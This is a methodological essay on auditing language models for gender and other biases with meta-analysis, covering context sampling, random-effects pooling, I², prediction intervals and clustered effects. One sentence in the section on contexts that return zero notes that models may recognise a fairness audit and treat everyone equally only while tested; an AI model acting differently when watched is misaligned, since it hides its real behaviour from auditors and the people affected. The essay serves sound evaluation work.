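Random draws estimate the average and the between-context spread, but they can miss rare contexts. If 5 per cent of contexts have an unusual property, twenty random draws will include none of them about 36 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense for the auditor to estimate the average from random draws, then add a few deliberately chosen contexts and report those separately.

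Choosing contexts at random can work better than choosing them with an algorithm. *AExGym* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared random selection with a D-optimal design, which picks the sites whose recorded features should allow a regression model to be estimated most precisely. The data came from seven microcredit trials in different countries, and the task was to predict the sign of the effect at the remaining sites after seeing the effects at a few. Random selection predicted more signs correctly and kept improving as it saw more sites, while the D-optimal design stagnated. A likely reason is that D-optimal designs favour sites with extreme features, which helps only if the assumed relationship between the features and the effect is right.

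This result comes from one dataset and one optimised rule, and other studies favour optimisation. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used data from South Asia and found that policies based on randomly selected sites were much less efficient than policies based on optimal ones. Choosing the sites with the largest expected effects also led to less efficient policies. *Where To Experiment* reports that optimised selection beat random selection in moderate to large problems, when the recorded features were moderately informative about the effects, and when the available sites did not represent the target population.

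*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule that an auditor could adopt fairly directly. For every pair of sites, the researcher states the largest difference in effect that she considers possible. She treats these differences as distances and picks the k sites that minimise the total distance from each site of interest to its nearest tested site. To predict the effect at an untested site, she uses only the result from the nearest tested one. Averaging several sites would reduce the noise, but if effects may differ a lot, the added bias outweighs that gain. Under these conditions, the rule minimises the worst-case loss among all nonrandom ways of choosing k sites.

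All these rules require some knowledge of which sites have similar effects. An auditor testing whether a lean reverses usually doesn't know that yet, so random draws within strata are the safer default. The k-median rule is more attractive when she can test only five or six contexts and has earlier audits to help her judge the distances between contexts.

### Test materials are a sample too

Besides contexts, an auditor chooses documents, names and wordings, and these choices can also determine the sign. The best evidence comes from experiments on people. *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes how 15 research teams independently wrote materials to test the same five psychology questions, which were phrased neutrally, without the expected answer. The teams produced 64 sets of materials, and more than 15,000 participants in two samples received sets at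 random, so differences between participants cannot explain differences between the results. For four of the five questions, different sets of materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

One question was whether people admit to having automatic negative associations with stereotyped groups. The effect was how far the average answer was from the neutral point of the scale. Pooled over thirteen questionnaires, it was +0.07 standard deviations in the first sample, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.37, and −0.07 in the second. Nearly all the variance between the questionnaires came from real differences between the materials, and only about 1 per cent came from chance. Someone who saw only the pooled averages might conclude that people hover around neutral and mistake these differences for noise.

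For the five questions in the first sample, chance explained between 1 and 24 per cent of the variance. Careless work by a few teams doesn't seem to explain the rest, because no team got consistently larger effects than the others, and leaving out the 18 sets that independent scientists rated least informative hardly changed the results.

Some of the opposite signs probably came from teams measuring different things under the same name, as Slough and Tyson warn. This limits what the study shows about reversals of a single effect. But an auditor faces the same problem if she writes one prompt and one set of résumés and then describes the result as the model's attitude to women.

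*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) treated experimental designs as a random sample. Research teams submitted 95 designs for testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. Fifty were selected at random, and 45 went ahead with about 400 participants each. When all the designs used the same analysis, the average effect was −0.086 standard deviations. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average. At the 5 per cent level, seven designs gave a significant negative effect, two gave a significant positive effect and 36 gave neither, a pattern that readers often dismiss as "mixed".

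*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) calculates the uncertainty of a single design's result by adding the variance between designs to the sampling variance. In Huber and colleagues' experiments, the typical sampling error was about 0.11 and the standard deviation between designs was 0.17, so the uncertainty about the average effect over all designs is √(0.11² + 0.17²), or about 0.20. A study that reports only the 0.11 makes its result look almost twice as precise as it is.

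Holzmeister and colleagues also found that allowing for differences between populations multiplied the standard error by a median of 1.08, while allowing for differences between designs multiplied it by 3.36. The design figure comes from only two projects, those by Landy and Huber and their colleagues. The population figure has a different weakness, because any judgement about differences between populations depends on the sampling frame, as Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) argue in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*. The same applies to contexts. An auditor who tests ten similar customer-service assistants will find a small between-context spread, but cannot infer from it how the model behaves in hiring.

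*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners' answers, shows how to include materials in a study's design. It treats the wordings of an instruction as random draws from all the wordings the researcher would accept, and treats repeated runs the same way. Models may be a random sample or a fixed set. The researcher uses a first study to estimate how much each source contributes to the variance, and then predicts how dependable an average over any number of prompts and runs would be. In an audit of one model, the model is fixed, while documents, names and wordings are random.

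The auditor should also vary the materials across contexts. If a hundred contexts all use the same twenty résumés, any quirk in those résumés pushes every result in the same direction. Adding contexts won't average out that effect, and the tendency will appear to keep its sign more reliably than it does.

### Equal weights can cancel a lean

Suppose a model favours women by 2 points when it screens applications and disfavours them by 2 points when it ranks a shortlist. An auditor tests 50 contexts of each kind and gets an average of zero. But if screening makes up 80 per cent of real use, the deployment-weighted effect is

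0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = +1.2 points

or 12,000 outcomes per million uses. The balanced sample gave the two tasks equal importance, which looks fair but doesn't match how people use the model.

To check for this, the auditor can calculate the average with equal weights and again with traffic weights, and look at each stratum separately. If the two averages differ much, the effects in high-traffic contexts differ from those in the rest. The remedy is to report the traffic-weighted average for total outcomes, alongside the figure for each stratum.

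If she doesn't know the exact shares, she can work out the share at which the average would be zero. If the effect is +a in one stratum and −b in the other, the average is zero when the first stratum's share is b/(a + b), which is 50 per cent here. If she is confident that screening accounts for between 65 and 90 per cent of use, the overall effect is between +0.6 and +1.6 points, so she can say it is positive without knowing its exact size. If the effect in ranking were −6 instead, the break-even share would be 75 per cent, which is within her range, and she would need better traffic data before she could name a direction.

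### More repetitions do not replace more contexts

An auditor who can afford 10,000 pairs has to decide how to spread them. With k contexts drawn at random and n pairs in each, the variance of the average effect is

tau²/k + sigma²/(kn)

where tau is the between-context spread and sigma is the standard deviation of the results of single pairs within a context. In the loan example above, where the decision changed in 33 of 576 pairs, sigma was about 24 points. Suppose that tau² is 1.5, so that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

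| Contexts | Pairs in each | tau²/k | sigma²/(kn) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.058 | 0.46 |
| 10 | unlimited | 0.150 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.058 | 0.24 |

If the average comes out at +0.8 points, the 95 per cent interval from ten contexts runs from about −0.1 to +1.7, and the lean looks like noise. From a hundred contexts, with the same number of pairs, the interval runs from about +0.3 to +1.3. Even unlimited pairs in the original ten contexts would be less precise than 10,000 pairs spread over a hundred. (With only ten contexts the true interval is a little wider still, because the auditor also has to estimate tau from them.)

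Measurements of language models show the same limit on repetition. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that differences between tasks accounted for 59 to 95 per cent of the variance in scores on a coding benchmark, depending on the model. Running the same tasks again can only reduce the remainder. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of calls between questions, prompt wordings and repeats on a general-knowledge test. About 80 per cent of the variance came from the questions, so the best plan was to use every available question first and then vary the wording. This roughly halved the error. A plan that only added questions stopped improving once every question was in use.

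New contexts cost more to prepare than new pairs, of course. If one more context costs as much as c pairs, the formula gives the best number of pairs per context as

n = (sigma/tau) × √c

With the figures above, sigma/tau is about 20. If preparing a context costs as much as 25 pairs, about 100 pairs per context is best. The design with 1,000 pairs per context makes sense only if preparing a context costs at least as much as 2,500 pairs, which seems unlikely when the work is mainly collecting documents and writing a prompt.

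The first term also shrinks if the auditor tests a large part of a finite list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives this for benchmark questions, where sampling M of N questions multiplies the variance between questions by (1 − M/N). In the stratified example above, the auditor tested all 20 housing contexts, so the choice of contexts adds no error to that stratum.

To see whether too few contexts are the problem, she can compare the two terms in the variance. If tau²/k is larger, she needs more contexts. But if she also wants to know the sign in particular contexts, she shouldn't spread her pairs too thinly. With 100 pairs in a context, the standard error for that context is 2.4 points, twice tau. With 1,000 pairs, it is 0.76 points. Spreading pairs across many contexts works well for a claim about the average, but a claim about every context requires enough pairs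 in each one to detect a reversal.

### Contexts that can only return zero

Suppose an auditor tests 50 contexts. In 20 of them, the model favours women by 2 points. In the other 30, it accepts all her test applicants, so the gap is zero. The average gap is 0.8 points in favour of women. If her threshold is one point, she will conclude that the lean is too small to matter, even though the true effect might be 2 points in all 50 contexts.

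A zero is correct if the real applicants in a context are also strong enough for the model to accept them all, because its lean then changes no outcomes there. That zero belongs in the average, weighted by the context's share of traffic. A zero is misleading when the auditor's cases are more clear-cut than the real ones.

Basu and Chakraborty ran a small hiring exercise in which a model had to choose one of three candidates with comparable qualifications. When they changed the date from 1985 to 2024, the share of runs in which GPT-3.5 chose a candidate known for diversity leadership rose from 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. The Claude and Gemini models always chose the candidate with a Harvard MBA and experience at McKinsey. The date didn't change their choices here, but that doesn't show that they ignore it, since it might still sway a closer decision.

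A model's weak grasp of a language can also produce zeros. On questions written directly in Swahili, all four models in that comparison chose the stereotype 0 per cent of the time, and in Yoruba they chose it 0 to 6 per cent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty think this reflects limited language ability rather than less bias. That is plausible, because the rates on translated questions were close to those in English. But it may not fully explain the result, since the English rates on directly written questions were also low, at 3 to 16 per cent, and the rates in Hausa were higher than in English.

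A third source of zeros is a context that the model can recognise as a test. Models that recognise a fairness audit may treat everyone equally during it, as Vohra and Ravikiran's tied rankings suggest.

To check a context, the auditor can look at its approval rate and number of discordant pairs. She can also add a difference that ought to matter, such as a lower income on a loan application. If this changes no decisions either, the context can't reveal a lean. If the model may handle a language poorly, she can ask it simple comprehension questions or count how often it picks an unrelated answer. To test whether the model recognised the audit, she can ask it afterwards what the task was, though its answer may not be reliable.

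Auditors can avoid this problem by using real documents, including borderline ones, and presenting them as the employer or lender would. They may exclude contexts that can't show an effect, but they should set the rule in advance and base it on the approval rate or the planted difference. Excluding contexts because their measured effect was zero would exaggerate the lean.

### A property that nobody recorded

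Suppose half of a model's contexts tell it to give reasons for its decisions, and it favours women by 3 points in these and men by 1 point in the others. The average is +1 and tau is 2. To an auditor who records the task and the language but not this instruction, the effects seem to vary at random. With ten contexts, this spread alone gives the average a standard error of 0.63 points, so she can't distinguish +1 from zero. If she had recorded the instruction, she would have found two consistent leans.

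She can check whether the variation is random by splitting the documents in each context into two halves, measuring the effect in each half and correlating the two results across contexts. Sampling noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so if noise were the only source of variation, the correlation would be around zero. In this example, with 1,000 pairs per context and a sigma of 24, it would be about 0.78. With only 100 pairs it would be about 0.26 and easy to miss, which is another reason to test at least some contexts with many pairs. A high correlation means that the contexts differ systematically, but it doesn't identify the cause.

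The remedy begins with logging every property of a context that might matter, including the full system prompt, the answer format, the length of the documents and the model version. These are much easier to record during the test than to reconstruct afterwards. EGAP warns that a recorded property may still only stand in for an unrecorded one. For example, contexts that ask for reasons might also have longer documents. The best way to separate the two is for the auditor to set the property herself, by running the same documents with and without the request for reasons.

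Basu and Chakraborty's grid presents every question in every style, so a difference between styles can't come from the choice of questions. Five of six models chose stereotypes 3 to 7 percentage points more often when a claim was presented as gossip rather than as a direct statement. In a second test with 4,229 questions, gossip made the Llama and Mistral models choose stereotypes less often and MiMo V2 choose them more often. If an analyst had pooled these models without recording which was which, the opposite effects would have partly cancelled, and gossip would have seemed to have an erratic effect or none.

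### Reversals that exist only in the sample

A poor choice of contexts can also create the opposite error. Suppose a model favours women by 2 points for junior posts and men by 2 points for senior posts, in both English and Dutch. Junior posts make up 80 per cent of the English sample and 20 per cent of the Dutch sample. The model then favours women by an average of 1.2 points in English and men by 1.2 points in Dutch, so language appears to reverse the lean even though it has no effect.

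The auditor can detect the mistake by comparing the two languages separately for junior and senior posts, where they agree. She can prevent it by testing the same mix of posts in each language, or correct it by reweighting both samples to a common mix. If Dutch employers use the model mostly for senior posts, −1.2 is still the right figure for its effect on outcomes in Dutch. But she would be wrong to attribute that figure to the language, or to expect the same result from a Dutch employer who hires juniors.

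When an audit compares different people instead of swapped versions of the same document, an uneven sample can produce a reversal even if the model leans the same way everywhere. Suppose that it approves 80 per cent of strong applications from men and 82 per cent from women, and 40 and 42 per cent of weak ones. In one context, 60 per cent of the men's applications are strong but only 40 per cent of the women's:

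| | Strong applications | Weak applications | All applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| Women | 82% | 42% | 58% |

The model's 2-point preference for women now looks like a 6-point penalty. Attribute swaps prevent this error by putting every document into both groups, but only if the schedule works as intended. It failed in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, where Black-sounding names got the weaker applications. The auditor should therefore confirm that both groups received applications of the same average quality in every context before concluding that the preference reversed.

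## Pooling contexts: heterogeneity statistics and prediction intervals

When an auditor measures a tendency in a well-chosen set of contexts, the estimates differ partly because of sampling noise and partly because the contexts differ. Meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines the results of separate studies, has standard methods for separating these two sources of variation. Most of these methods come from medicine, where each study is a trial, and an auditor can apply them by treating each context as a study.

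Suppose that the auditor has tested ten contexts and found these effects, in percentage points in favour of women:

3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, −2

Each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, about the same as the estimate from 576 pairs in the loan example. Eight estimates are positive and one is negative, but with standard errors of this size, some of those signs may be wrong.

### Separating spread from noise

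The average is 1.5. Cochran's Q compares the scatter around that average with the scatter that noise alone would produce:

Q = sum of (estimate − average)²/(standard error)²

The average in this formula weights each estimate by 1/(standard error)². The standard errors here are equal, so the weighted average equals the plain average, and Q is 22.5. The context with an estimate of −2 contributes 12.25 of that.

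If all ten contexts had the same true effect, Q would be about 9, one less than the number of contexts. It would reach 22.5 only about 7 times in 1,000, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true effects differ.

The excess over 9 shows by how much. Many analysts use the DerSimonian–Laird estimator, which Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, also take as their starting point:

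tau² = (Q − (K − 1))/(S₁ − S₂/S₁)

K is the number of contexts, S₁ is the sum of the weights, and S₂ is the sum of their squares. With ten weights of 1, the denominator is 9, so tau² is 13.5/9 = 1.5 and tau is about 1.22 points. When Q is smaller than K − 1, the formula gives a negative number and the analyst sets tau² to zero.

I² expresses the same excess as a share of Q:

I² = (Q − (K − 1))/Q = 13.5/22.5 = 60%

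This means that roughly 60 per cent of the variance in the ten estimates comes from real differences and 40 per cent from noise.

The random-effects mean, again 1.5 here, weights each estimate by 1/(standard error² + tau²). Including tau² matters when some contexts have far more data than others. If one context had a standard error of 0.1 and the rest had 1, weighting by noise alone would give that context 100 times the weight of each of the others. Including tau² reduces this to 1.7 times, because even a perfect measurement of one context provides little information about the other nine. These weights reflect precision, not how much each context is used, so the deployment-weighted effect still needs traffic weights.

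The standard error of the random-effects mean is √(2.5/10) = 0.5. Assuming one common effect would give 0.32, which is too small. This mistake is common in medicine. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) examined 31 of Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence, all of which had assumed a common effect, and found that I² was above 25 per cent in 26 of them.

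Q, I² and tau don't measure direction. If the auditor added 5 points to every estimate, all ten would be positive, but the three statistics would stay the same. To assess direction, she has to compare tau with the mean.

A nonsignificant Q test is weak evidence that the effects agree. Suppose a model's true effects have a mean of +0.5 and a standard deviation across contexts (tau) of 0.7, so that the effect is negative in about 24 per cent of contexts. With ten contexts and a standard error of 1 in each, the Q test would detect the variation in only about one audit in four.

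### Why I² does not show how far effects range

Many researchers read I² as the amount of variation between studies. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, explain why that is wrong. Higgins helped to introduce the statistic in 2002, and a paper promoting it has more than 60,000 citations. Written in terms of tau,

I² = tau²/(tau² + typical sampling variance)

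so an auditor can raise it just by running more pairs, with no change in the model. All the audits in this table have a mean of +1.5:

| tau | Standard error in each context | I² | Contexts with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 3 | 14% | 89% |
| 1.22 | 1 | 60% | 89% |
| 1.22 | 0.1 | 99% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 96% | practically 100% |

The last column assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution. In the bottom row, nearly every context has an effect between 1.4 and 1.6 points, yet I² is 96 per cent because the measurements are very precise. In the top row, I² is only 14 per cent, although one context in nine has an effect in the opposite direction.

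Higgins and López-López report that across 134 meta-analyses of how common various conditions are, the median I² was 96.9 per cent, largely because such studies can be huge. Audits of language models will probably produce similar values, since swapped pairs are easy to produce in large numbers. The familiar labels of "low", "moderate" and "high" for 25, 50 and 75 per cent don't help either, because Higgins and colleagues proposed them only for randomised trials. I² also depends on the formula used. For one set of 13 vaccine trials, different versions ranged from 47.4 to 94.2 per cent.

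Higgins and López-López advise researchers to report tau when they want to describe how much effects vary. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only about a quarter of the meta-analyses in its sample reported tau or tau².

### Two intervals for two questions

The confidence interval for the mean uses its standard error of 0.5 and a multiplier of 2.26, from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom:

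1.5 ± 2.26 × 0.5 = 0.4 to 2.6

The prediction interval is for the true effect in a new context from the same population. That effect is uncertain because the auditor doesn't know the mean exactly and because contexts differ from the mean, so the formula adds the two variances:

1.5 ± 2.26 × √(1.5 + 0.25) = −1.5 to 4.5

(The original version by Higgins and colleagues uses eight degrees of freedom, which makes the interval about 0.1 points wider.)

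The confidence interval excludes zero, so the auditor has good evidence that the model favours women on average, at least when contexts are weighted equally. But the prediction interval includes zero, so she can't promise a new customer that the model will favour women in their setting. If she tested 1,000 contexts from the same population and tau stayed at 1.22, the confidence interval would shrink to 1.4 to 1.6. The prediction interval would only shrink to about −0.9 to 3.9, because it includes real differences between contexts, which more data can't remove.

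Researchers often confuse an average effect with a common one. Riley and colleagues read 44 Cochrane reviews with random-effects analyses, and none correctly described the pooled result as an average effect.

A prediction interval for the true effect is also narrower than the range of estimates a new audit might produce. Measuring an eleventh context with a standard error of 1 adds 1 to the variance, so the estimate could fall anywhere from −2.3 to 5.3, and a result of −2 would be no reason to reject the earlier analysis.

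The largest survey of how often an average effect might disappear or reverse in a new setting comes from medicine. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) examined 3,263 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews. The mean effect was significant in 920 of them, and 479 of those had an I² above zero. Of these 479, 72.4 per cent had a prediction interval that included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 20.3 per cent, the interval included an effect as large as the mean but with the opposite sign.

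The prediction interval reached zero in 28 per cent of the meta-analyses with an I² below 30 per cent, and in 98 per cent of those with an I² above 60 per cent. In this collection, where most meta-analyses pooled only a few trials, a high I² was therefore some indication that the effect's sign might vary. In a large audit, where estimates are far more precise, the effects could all be positive at the same I².

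### An interval that includes zero is not a reversal

A prediction interval can include zero because effects really differ in sign, or because the analyst has too little data to rule out zero. In 148 of the 347 meta-analyses whose interval reached zero, IntHout and colleagues found no trial with an estimate in the opposite direction. The intervals therefore don't show that about 72 per cent of those treatments do harm somewhere.

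Suppose an auditor tests four contexts and gets a mean of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.4, and a tau of 0.5. If the mean and tau were exactly right, about one context in 740 would have a negative effect. But with four contexts the multiplier is 3.18, and the prediction interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5. Uncertainty about the mean and tau is almost the only reason the interval includes zero.

The ten-context audit has the same problem to a lesser degree. The auditor can find the values of tau² that are compatible with her data by asking for which ones the scatter would be neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. The 95 per cent interval for tau runs from 0.43 to 2.71. At the lower end, practically every context would be positive. So the interval of −1.5 to 4.5 doesn't show that any context reverses, and neither does the estimate of −2 by itself. If the model above is right, the best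 guess for that context moves towards the mean:

1.5 + 0.6 × (−2 − 1.5) = −0.6

where 0.6 is tau²/(tau² + 1). The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.77, which leaves a chance of about 22 per cent that the true effect there is positive. Establishing a reversal takes a separate test.

The auditor can still estimate how likely a guess about the direction in a new context is to be wrong. IntHout and colleagues use the same t distribution to calculate the chance that a new study's true effect lies on the other side of zero. In their example, steroids for nasal polyps were clearly beneficial on average, but the chance that they would have no benefit or do harm in a new setting was 14.7 per cent. In the ten-context audit, the chance of a reversal is about 14 per cent. If one point is the smallest effect that matters, the chance of a reversal large enough to matter (an effect below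 −1) is only about 5 per cent.

### The share of contexts above zero

For the majority claim, the auditor needs the share of contexts with a positive effect. If true effects follow a normal distribution, this share depends only on the ratio of the mean to tau. Here the ratio is 1.5/1.22, or 1.22, which gives a share of 89 per cent.

| Mean ÷ tau | Contexts with the same sign as the mean |
|---|---|
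| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The 89 per cent is higher than the 86 per cent implied by the chance of a wrong sign in a new context because its calculation assumes the estimated mean and tau are exact. Both estimates are very imprecise. Even with the mean held at 1.5, plausible values of tau give shares from 71 to nearly 100 per cent.

In *New metrics for meta-analyses of heterogeneous effects*, Mathur and VanderWeele propose reporting the share of effects above a positive threshold and the share below a negative one, as the Global Flourishing Study does. The normal distribution puts 66 per cent of contexts above a threshold of +1 and 2 per cent below a threshold of −1. These two shares are more useful than the share above zero alone, which counts an effect of +0.01 even though it changes almost nothing.

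Their first method relied on normally distributed effects. In *Robust metrics and sensitivity analyses for meta-analyses of heterogeneous effects*, the same two statisticians offer a version that doesn't. The obvious alternative to a normal curve is to count the estimates themselves, but noise spreads them out too far. In the example, the estimates have a variance of 2.5 and the true effects only 1.5. The solution is to pull each estimate towards the mean until the variance is right. *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses for wave 1* gives that study's formula:

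calibrated effect = mean + (estimate − mean) × √(tau²/(tau² + sampling variance))

The square root here is 0.77. The calibrated effects are 2.7 (three times), 1.9 (three times), 1.1 (twice), 0.3 and −1.2. Nine of the ten are above zero, eight are above +1, and one is below −1. With ten contexts, the estimated share can only change in steps of 10 per cent, so the difference between the 10 per cent below −1 here and the 2 per cent from the normal curve is due to a single context.

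Economists have applied the same reasoning to development programmes. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2019) used 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, such as cash transfers and bed nets, to try to predict the sign of one evaluation's effect from other evaluations of the same programme and outcome. In a World Bank post, Vivalt describes leaving out one evaluation at a time and fitting a random-effects model to the rest.

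In the 2019 version, the median chance of predicting the sign correctly was 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The chance reached 90 per cent for only a few combinations, including bed nets and malaria, and was only slightly above 50 per cent for most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training. In the version published in 2020, the median is 61 per cent, according to *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design. If effects are normally distributed with a known mean and tau, 67 per cent corresponds to a tau a little over twice the mean, and 61 per cent to a tau about three and a half times the mean.

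A large mean didn't guarantee a stable sign. Vivalt sorted 57 combinations by the size of the mean and by tau². Of the 19 with the largest means, 13 were also among those with the largest tau², and for these the sign was predictable only 66 per cent of the time. Only one of the 19 had a small tau², and its sign was predictable 98 per cent of the time. These percentages don't carry over to audits, because development programmes differ from one another in more ways than two deployments of the same model do, but they show that predicting a sign from the mean alone can be unreliable.

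### Why counting significant contexts misleads

A simpler way to summarise an audit is to count the contexts that lean significantly in each direction, which statisticians call vote counting. In the ten-context example, six contexts are significantly positive, one is significantly negative and three are not significant.

Suppose the auditor had run 17 per cent fewer pairs and got the same ten estimates. Each standard error would be 1.1 instead of 1, so the three estimates of 2 and the one of −2 would no longer be significant. The count would change to three positive, none negative and seven undecided. A reader might conclude that the model shows no lean in most contexts and never reverses, even though the effects had not changed.

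The problem is worse when effects are small. If the true effect is exactly +1 in all ten contexts and each standard error is 1, each test has only a 17 per cent chance of being significant, so on average fewer than two of the ten will be. The pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.32 and will usually be significant. Adding contexts makes the pooled estimate more precise but doesn't improve the vote count. With a hundred contexts, about 83 tests will still be non-significant.

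An early draft of *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* reports such a count. For the average combination of programme and outcome, 37 per cent of the studies were positive and significant, 5 per cent were negative and significant, and 58 per cent were not significant. Readers can't tell from the count alone whether the 58 per cent had no effect, a small effect or too few participants. An auditor who wants to show individual contexts should therefore print each estimate with its standard error, so that readers can pool the estimates themselves.

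### Coverage when contexts are few

A 95 per cent prediction interval should contain the true effect in a new context 95 per cent of the time. With few contexts, the standard formula often gives intervals that fall below this rate, because it treats its estimate of tau² as the true value and only roughly corrects for the error in that estimate. In simulations with 3 to 25 studies, Nagashima and colleagues found that these intervals contained the true effect in a new study about 90 per cent of the time.

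Their remedy is a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a value of tau² from the range that the data support, recalculates the mean with that value, and then draws a new effect. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the drawn effects forms the interval. In nearly all the simulations, the interval's coverage was close to 95 per cent, even with three studies.

The correction can change the conclusion about sign. Riley and colleagues calculated an interval of −0.83 to −0.02 for antidepressants against fibromyalgia pain, where negative numbers mean less pain, and concluded that the drugs would help "in at least 95% of the individual study settings". With the bootstrap, Nagashima and colleagues got −0.89 to 0.02 from the same 22 estimates. A shift of only 0.04 in the upper end was enough to make the interval include zero, so basing a decision on whether it does would be unwise.

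Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Edgington's Method for Random-Effects Meta-Analysis Part II*, also allow for uncertainty in tau², and they allow the prediction interval to be asymmetric when the data are. They applied several methods to seven trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The standard method gave a 9 per cent chance that a new trial's true effect would be zero or harmful, while their full method gave 26 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the uncertainty in tau², because a version of their method that treated the estimate of tau² as exact also gave 9 per cent. With only seven trials, that estimate was very imprecise, at 0.03 with a confidence interval from 0 to 2.13.

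Even a method with correct coverage achieves that coverage only on average over many audits. Suppose the true mean is 1.5 and the true tau is 1.22, and many auditors each test ten contexts with standard errors of 1. By chance, about 6 per cent of them will get a Q below 9 and estimate tau as zero. Their prediction intervals will be only 1.4 points wide and will contain at most 44 per cent of the true effects. About one auditor in nine will estimate tau² at twice its true value or more and get an interval that contains over 99 per cent of the true effects. No auditor can tell from her own interval which group she is in. This is why Riley and colleagues' "at least 95%" was too strong.

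A tau estimate of zero is therefore suspect when there are few contexts. IntHout and colleagues took the 441 significant meta-analyses with an estimated I² of zero and assumed a modest I² of 20 per cent instead. The prediction interval then included zero in about three-quarters of them.

A single context can also decide the result. If the customer behind the estimate of −2 had refused to take part, the other nine contexts would have given a mean of 1.9, a tau of 0.33 and a prediction interval of 0.8 to 3.0. The auditor would have reported that the lean is very likely to keep its sign. She should repeat the analysis leaving out one context at a time, although this can't reveal contexts that never entered the audit. Selective reporting is more damaging. Replicability-Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) describes how, when effects are centred on zero and only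 positive estimates survive, a model that doesn't allow for the selection fits a normal curve to the surviving half and finds a positive mean.

Nagashima and colleagues consider the standard prediction interval valid with about 25 or more studies. With ten contexts, a corrected interval is better, and the auditor should publish it with the individual estimates and the range for tau.

### When effects form two clusters

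The 89 per cent and the prediction interval both assume that true effects follow a normal distribution. Language models give good reasons to doubt this, since one line in a system prompt may switch a tendency on or off. All the distributions below have the same mean and tau as the ten-context example:

| True effects | Share above zero |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 89% |
| Half at 0.3, half at 2.7 | 100% |
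| 90% at 1.9, 10% at −2.2 | 90% |
| 60% at 2.5, 40% just below zero | 60% |

By Cantelli's inequality, the mean and tau alone therefore guarantee only that at least about 60 per cent of contexts are not negative. The prediction interval can also fail, because if a tenth of the contexts are at −2.2, all of them fall outside the interval of −1.5 to 4.5. A customer in one of those contexts would get a reversal larger than the average lean, although the reported interval would have made this look very unlikely.

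Another example is the model from the previous section, which favours women by 3 points when the prompt asks for reasons and men by 1 point otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its tau is 2, so the normal curve puts 69 per cent of contexts above zero, but the true figure is 50 per cent. Calibrated effects get closer, but they need enough data in each context to be accurate. With standard errors of 1, noise blurs the two clusters together and about 60 per cent of the calibrated effects are positive. With standard errors of 0.3, the figure is very close to 50 per cent.

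Adding contexts doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the distribution, but it makes the error easier to notice. With several dozen precise estimates, the auditor can plot them and look for a gap. She can also fit a more flexible distribution, which did better than the normal one in Replicability-Index's simulations when the true effects were not normally distributed. If she finds two clusters, she should report them separately and look for the property that divides them, because none of this model's contexts has an effect close to the average of +1.

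### Contexts that share materials or models

The formulas assume that sampling errors are independent across contexts, but they aren't if all ten contexts use the same résumés. Q measures only differences between contexts, so it doesn't reflect the error they share.

Suppose that a quarter of the sampling variance in each context comes from the shared résumés. The scatter of the estimates then contains less noise than the auditor thinks, so the real tau² is 1.75 and not 1.5. The shared error also stays in the mean, whose standard error rises from 0.5 to 0.71, and the intervals change as follows:

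| | Independent errors | Shared résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 0.4 to 2.6 | −0.1 to 3.1 |
| Prediction interval | −1.5 to 4.5 | −1.9 to 4.9 |

The ten estimates are the same, but the average lean is no longer statistically significant. If every context uses the same documents, using many of them reduces the shared error. Giving each context its own documents removes the shared error, but any differences between the documents then become part of tau.

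Other differences in method also inflate tau, so Slough and Tyson's warning about comparing studies with different designs applies to pooling too. Riley and colleagues make the related point that biases in flawed trials widen the prediction interval, as any genuine differences do.

To estimate how one model behaves, an auditor can include everything its contexts have in common in the mean. Predicting the effect for a new model also requires accounting for variation between models. Suppose an auditor tests five models in ten contexts each and wants to predict the effect for a sixth. Let the variance between models be 1 and the variance between contexts within a model be 0.5, and ignore sampling noise. Treating the 50 results as independent gives the mean a standard error of 0.17. The correct figure is √(1/5 + 0.5/50) = 0.46, because the variance between models is averaged over only five models.

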